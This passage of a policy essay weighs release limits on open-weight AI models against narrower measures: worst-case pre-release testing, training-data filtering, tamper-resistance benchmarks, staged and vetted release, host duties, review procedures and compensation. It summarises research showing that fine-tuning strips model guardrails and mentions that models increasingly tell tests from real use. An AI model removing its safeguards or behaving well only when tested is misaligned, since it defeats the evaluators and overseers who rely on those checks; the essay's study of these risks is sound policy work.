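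Cheap online access to closed models is a partial substitute for open-weight models. The price of a given level of performance fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that low prices still leave a country dependent on foreign companies and send its data abroad. *Open Science, Closed Models* found that, among papers from the Global South that worked with AI models, the share relying only on online access to closed models rose from 0.4 to 10 percent, the highest of any group. These scientists may have found a good substitute, or they may be unable to run anything better themselves.

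The largest open models do little for these countries directly, since few institutions there own enough chips to run Kimi K3. A ban that removes small models from Hugging Face would hurt these countries more than a threshold that covers only the largest ones.

### Who has a substitute

A limit on future releases leaves legitimate users with an older model instead of the newest one. They can keep using models they have already downloaded, unless a law also forbids use, because developers cannot recall released weights. For the same reason, a dangerous release cannot be undone.

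| User | Ban on Chinese models in the US | Ban on all new open models | Block on dangerous new models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| American startup that needs cheap programming help | Amazon Ergo, or a closed model | Older open models, or a closed model | Every other model |
| Hospital that must keep records on its own machines | Ergo or another American model | Older open models, which fall further behind | Every other model |
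| Team investigating a break-in | American open models, or a closed model that doesn't refuse | Older open models, possibly weaker than the attacker's | A weaker open model, or special access to a closed one |
| Safety researcher | American open models | Older open models | No way to study the blocked model without its developer's help |
| Farmer with a model on a phone in East Africa | Little change, unless American hosts remove the files | The present model, but no better ones | Almost certainly no change |

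A ban on Chinese models would currently set most American users back about three months, the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, and they would also have to pay whatever more the alternatives cost. The burden would have been greater before Amazon published Ergo on December 1, and it could grow again if American companies stopped releasing open models.

Losing access to the newest open-weight model is a small loss compared with detention. A developer can use a slightly older model, but a prisoner has no substitute for his freedom, and money doesn't give him back a year spent in a cell. If a startup has to pay more for its AI, it can calculate what it lost, and a government that thought the rule necessary could compensate it.

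The comparison is less one-sided for the few users who have no substitute. If a clinic cannot legally use closed models, and a limit keeps it from getting a better open model that it would have used to catch tumours its doctors miss, some of its patients may die as a result. These patients are as innocent as the people the limit protects, and nobody has counted how many there are.

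## Narrower measures and procedural safeguards

The clinic's loss would be hard to defend if a lighter measure would have prevented the same harm. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have listed techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. They think several can reduce the danger meaningfully, especially in combination, but that none offers a hard guarantee. A category ban offers no guarantee either, because old copies survive and foreign developers keep publishing.

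### What the cold-medicine law can control

The American law on pseudoephedrine is a good example of a narrow measure. Besides the identification check and the log, it sets a cap of 3.6 grams a day and nine grams in 30 days. Nine grams is more than a month's supply at the full adult dose. Somebody with a cold spends an extra minute or two at the pharmacy and stays well below the cap. A methamphetamine cook needs far more and has to make repeated purchases, which the log records. Many states connect their pharmacies electronically, so the system can block a sale that would put a buyer over the limit.

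In a 2014 study of such restrictions, the economists Carlos Dobkin, Nancy Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg found that the rules reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by about 36 percent, but they saw little sign that people used less of the drug. Cooks paid other people to buy pills for them, and large producers in Mexico made up for the lost supply. The restrictions were still useful because home laboratories catch fire and poison residents, but even a well-designed control on a physical product mostly moved production elsewhere.

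The same scheme would work much worse for weights. A cook uses up his pills and has to buy more, but an attacker needs to download a model only once. A cap of one download per person would not restrict him, and the log would show one download for him, just as it would for a hospital. He could also get a copy from someone else, who would still have the original.

Controls like the pharmacy log have to apply to something people can't copy, such as synthetic DNA in the case of biological weapons. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of dangerous pathogens, and most laboratories would hardly notice. The Centre for Future Generations wants more rigorous screening. Screening works whichever AI model the buyer used, if any, but it fails if the buyer has a synthesis machine or finds a supplier that doesn't screen. Hacking requires no comparable ingredient,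 although the largest models do need scarce chips.

### Testing a model at its worst

Testing before release lets developers publish harmless models that a category ban would block. The developer of an open-weight model has to test both the version it plans to publish and what downloaders could turn that version into.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before publishing it in August 2025. OpenAI trained the model with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats, and on security contests in which it had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The resulting models still did worse in both fields than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level in each. Compared with other open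 models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the larger gpt-oss model scored within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. The best models in the comparison scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. DeepSeek and Moonshot already had open models that did about as well as gpt-oss, so publishing it added little to the existing danger.

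The Centre for Future Generations credits OpenAI with delaying the release for more testing, but notes that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (March 2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. A legal requirement for such tests would therefore change what most developers do.

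*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, proposes stricter danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open model can't monitor or exclude users. But models well below the frontier would need only a simplified evaluation, so a student who publishes a small translation model would not face the same process as a company like Moonshot.

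Testing has two serious weaknesses. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less informative. People also keep finding ways to make a model more capable after its release, for instance by giving it better tools or more time to reason. A developer can repeat the tests when these methods improve, but it can't take back weights it has already released.

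### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A keyword search let through documents containing fewer than two terms associated with biological threats, and a small language model judged the rest. In the last phase of training, the keyword search alone would have removed 9.36 percent of documents, while the two steps together removed 4.96 percent. Filtering used less than one percent as much computing power as training.

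The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics than unfiltered ones did, but performed as well on unrelated subjects. When the researchers attacked them by fine-tuning on the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 rounds of adjustment on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Defences added after training had failed at least ten times sooner.

This is the most encouraging technical result so far, but it has limits. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as these models, and the researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous work. A filtered model could still use dangerous information from a scientific paper if someone gave it one. Another defence helped with that, but no combination the team tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands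 of rounds of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars if the attacker has the right material. They also report that a version of filtering OpenAI tried on gpt-oss did not work.

Filtering also hurts some legitimate users. A model that knows little virology is less useful to a vaccine researcher, though the researcher can give it the relevant papers. The loss is harder to avoid in cybersecurity, because the knowledge that helps an attacker exploit a flaw also helps a defender fix it. Moonshot probably made K3.1 Pro less useful for investigating break-ins by leaving out hacking data. But everyone else still has a good general model, which a category ban would take away.

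### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers would lose less if they could leave the knowledge in the model and make the guardrails impossible to remove, but so far they can't. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. For each attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. The limit matters because a model that complies with every request but has lost its knowledge of chemistry isn't much use to a criminal.

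Every model, including five with special defences, scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. A defence called TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18, on a test where guessing earns about 0.10. Larger models were no safer. Fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to 0.93.

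The defences did better against weak attacks. In one trial, the attackers could adjust the model at most 64 times, using data that was 2 percent harmful. A defence called Booster cut the harm score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Another defence made innocent fine-tuning somewhat less likely to damage a model's guardrails. Both results are useful to a business that wants to adapt a model without accidentally making it dangerous.

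An attacker only has to remove a model's safeguards once. According to the Z.ai and Concordia framework, a skilled team can do this and publish the result for people who could not have done it themselves. The pharmacy cap doesn't have this weakness, because a cook who gets around it still has only one batch of pills.

### Stages and vetted users

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and let customers use it online. It released the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Under the framework, a model in the "green zone" can go straight to open release, one in the "yellow zone" needs restrictions or stages like these, and one in the "red zone" stays unpublished.

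For most users, a staged release only delays access, and it lets the developer see what people try to do with the model. But a patient criminal can behave well until the weights are released, and after that the earlier stages offer no protection against him. Staging therefore works better against hacking, where defenders can use the delay to repair software, than against biological misuse.

A developer can also stop short of full release and give the weights only to verified users, as the Centre for Future Generations suggests. A hospital could then get access by showing that it would use the model responsibly. But applicants would have to prove their good intentions, whereas critics of detention want the state to prove danger. The paperwork would also be easier for a large hospital than for a lone programmer in Nairobi.

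Vetting works only while every approved user keeps the model's weights secret. Suppose, hypothetically, that each user has a 0.5 percent chance per year of leaking them, through theft or a careless employee, and that the leaks are independent. With 20 users, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 percent. With 1,000, it is 99.3 percent. Such a leak happened after Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on the message board 4chan.

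Technical methods could let people use a model without holding all of its weights. Casper and colleagues describe keeping part of the model on the developer's server, or tying the model to secure hardware. But an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part, especially if it is small, and the hardware could be too expensive for smaller organisations. Running a model while its weights stay encrypted currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times larger.

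### Duties on hosts and penalties for offenders

Governments could also require platforms to refuse copies of a model that has failed its tests. This is still a release limit, but it applies to one model and doesn't require judging people who download other models. Hidden marks in the weights can help a platform recognise altered copies. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the main obstacle is getting platforms to build such checks into their systems. Casper and colleagues point out that sites such as Hugging Face already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary*, and testing each under attack would be very expensive.

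A host has no control over a file on a private drive. Khawam thinks export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. For the largest models, those are probably the companies that rent out chips.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* proposes spreading the work of preventing misuse much more widely. Social media companies would moderate content, security firms would fix flaws, and sellers of fertilizer and synthetic DNA would watch for people making weapons. According to the article, treating model safeguards as "silver bullets" has led to proposals that would make uploading, and even downloading, some open models a crime. Controls on fertilizer and DNA don't restrict most AI users, but they require many companies to cooperate, and rules that make each company spend money to protect strangers will meet resistance.

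Punishing only offenders restricts innocent users the least, but it comes too late when a first offence is catastrophic. Licence terms add little protection. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

### Safeguards for a decision to block

Some models may be too dangerous to publish even with these measures. A government that blocks one can still follow a fair procedure, and the protections that critics demand for detainees can be adapted fairly well to such decisions.

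| Safeguard | For a detainee | For an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A specific finding | Evidence that this person is dangerous | Tests of this model with its guardrails removed, compared with what people can already use |
| Disclosed evidence | The detainee can see and answer the case | The developer gets the results, and the public sees the threshold and the reasons |
| Independent review | A judge who can question the security service | A court or panel with experts who can repeat the tests |
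| A time limit | Release unless the state proves the danger again | The block expires unless new tests justify it |
| Last resort | No detention if a trial or supervision would do | No block if filtering, stages or vetted access would do |

The government should find it easier to disclose its evidence about a model than its evidence against an administrative detainee, because there is no informant to protect and a second laboratory can repeat the tests. It would still have to keep some details secret, such as the exact steps a model gave for making a pathogen. But it could show them to the developer's experts under strict conditions, which is more access than most administrative detainees' lawyers get.

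Independent reviewers need technical staff as well as powers. Israeli judges who saw only the security service's side found it very hard to challenge, and a judge without technical help would have the same trouble with a table of test scores. Reviewers should also hear from users, because what users would lose is part of deciding whether a block is excessive. A hospital, for example, can describe the effect on its patients, even though it can't show that the model is safe.

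Time limits make sense for blocks on models, because a block achieves much less once people can download an equally capable model from another country. Z.ai and Concordia also argue that the same ability may be tolerable later, if society has better defences by then. Mistakes have different consequences here than in detention. A developer whose model was wrongly blocked can publish it later, after users have lost some months, but nobody can undo the release of a model that the government wrongly allowed. That is a reason to let the government act quickly on incomplete evidence, and an equally good reason to require it to justify the block again soon with better evidence.

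The American order that led Anthropic to switch off two closed models in June 2026 came with few of these safeguards. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes the company's objection that the government had acted on "a narrow potential jailbreak". Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making this argument, said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* similarly complained that no rules set out how the government could turn such a model off. Ten days earlier, the White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

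The administration's review framework didn't fix this. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell which models it covers, and developers can hardly argue that their models fall below its threshold.

#### Protections borrowed from free speech

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes preventing such arrangements by including First Amendment protections in any system for licensing weights, although Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the American Constitution.

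American courts developed protections of this kind in film censorship cases. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that the censors would have approved the film, but still convicted him. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that, within a short, fixed time, a censor must either license a film or go to court to stop it. The censor must prove the case, and the court must decide promptly. Later decisions also required clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant.

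Applied to weights, these rules would keep officials from holding up a harmless model for a year by failing to review it. The government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, rather than the developer having to prove it was safe. Missing a deadline would be riskier with models than with films, because a model released by default might help amateurs make a virus, while an indecent film would only reach a few cinemas. A sensible version would let a judge briefly extend the block when unfinished tests already show a serious danger.

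Other lawyers doubt that the First Amendment applies. An article in Lawfare argues that a limit on sharing weights regulates what the weights do rather than what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code, which people can read and which expresses far more than a list of numbers. If so, Congress could license weights without Freedman's protections. The protections Vagle proposes would still be good rules for any official who decides what people may publish, even if the Constitution doesn't require them.

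### Paying the people who lose out

The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought that people could be justified in banning a risky activity and still owe compensation to someone they stopped. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a man with epilepsy whose neighbours forbid him to drive. He might never have an accident, but the risk is high enough for them to stop him. Driving is an ordinary activity that matters a great deal in most people's lives, so the ban leaves him worse off than everyone else. Nozick argued that those who gain safety from the ban must compensate him for that disadvantage, for example by paying what taxis cost him beyond the cost of running a car. They owe nothing to a man they forbid to play Russian roulette on strangers, because that isn't a normal part of anybody's life.

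He applied the same principle to preventive detention. People who want to confine someone for what he might do would have to compensate him, perhaps by housing him in a pleasant, guarded area with hotels and recreation. If they wouldn't pay for that, they couldn't confine him. No country houses suspected terrorists this way, and the principle would make most preventive detention unaffordable.

Compensating for release limits would cost much less. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's price comparisons, the closed model cost $9.05 more per task than the open one, so a startup that had to switch would pay $90,500 more for 10,000 tasks. The government could cover that with a subsidy. A clinic that can't send records to anyone would instead need something like a closed model sealed inside hardware on its premises.

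Nozick's principle would not cover everyone who complains. Using software at work is now about as ordinary as driving, so a user with no substitute has a fairly good claim, but one who can switch to an equally good model loses very little. Few companies publish frontier models, and one that wants to publish a model that could help start a pandemic may be closer to Nozick's man with the revolver. A developer whose harmless model falls under a category ban has a much better case. Nozick was tentative about where to draw these lines, and his examples concern people who lose something that others keep, so they apply less clearly to a limit on everybody.

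Compensation can also take the form of other models. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed a trade. The leading American laboratories have asked Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so they can work together against theft and distillation. In return, any laboratory that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those versions had passed independent risk evaluations.

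The proposal aims to reduce American dependence on Chinese models, but it would also replace part of what users lose under a release limit. The institute says many developers choose Chinese models because American open releases are one-off events that nobody can plan around. With a schedule, a hospital could expect a better model next year and decide whether to wait. Competition between hosting companies would also push prices towards the cost of computing.

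This might not help a team investigating a break-in, which may need a model as strong as the attacker's today, when the promised one might be a year old. A laboratory that didn't want antitrust protection would not have to release anything. If the companies used their freedom to cooperate on prices too, their customers would pay for the free models. The independent evaluation is essential, because without it a fixed schedule would push companies to publish a model whether or not it was safe.

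### When narrow measures fail

Defenders of stricter limits reply that narrower measures work worst against the most dangerous people. A state laboratory can undo tamper-resistant training and run the model on its own servers. A trained biologist can give a filtered model the papers that were left out of its training data. Threats of prison don't deter a terrorist who expects to die. These measures disproportionately stop amateurs and petty criminals.

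How much this matters depends on the harm. If a measure stops 90 percent of scams, it has prevented most of the harm, and the police can work on the rest. For a single catastrophe, the measure's value depends on how much it reduces the probability. In the earlier example of a release that brings $1 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster, filtering and staging would make the release worthwhile if they cut the chance of disaster from 0.5 to 0.05 percent. If they stop only amateurs, and amateurs account for half the danger, the chance is still 0.25 percent, and the release should not go ahead because it has a net expected loss of $1.5 billion.

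The reply is therefore right about some models, and supporters of openness partly accept it. Microsoft (2026) and the other signatories of the industry letter warn that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. But Z.ai, which is known for its open-weight models, agreed to a framework under which it would withhold a model that crossed a red line. The UK AI Security Institute also lists keeping high-risk models closed as a strong defence.

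That is an argument for blocking a particular model that has failed its tests. To justify a category ban, its supporters would have to show that testing can't separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Tests miss some dangerous models, and a government can allow for that by lowering the threshold for blocking, though this would also block some safe models. Even a very cautious threshold would not block the small model that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves on a farmer's phone.

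Foreign models are the hardest case for narrower measures. The US government can't make a Chinese developer such as Moonshot filter its training data or delay a release. It can only test the weights once they are public and forbid American companies to host a model that fails. By then, anyone who wanted a copy could already have one. A ban on all Chinese models has the same weakness.
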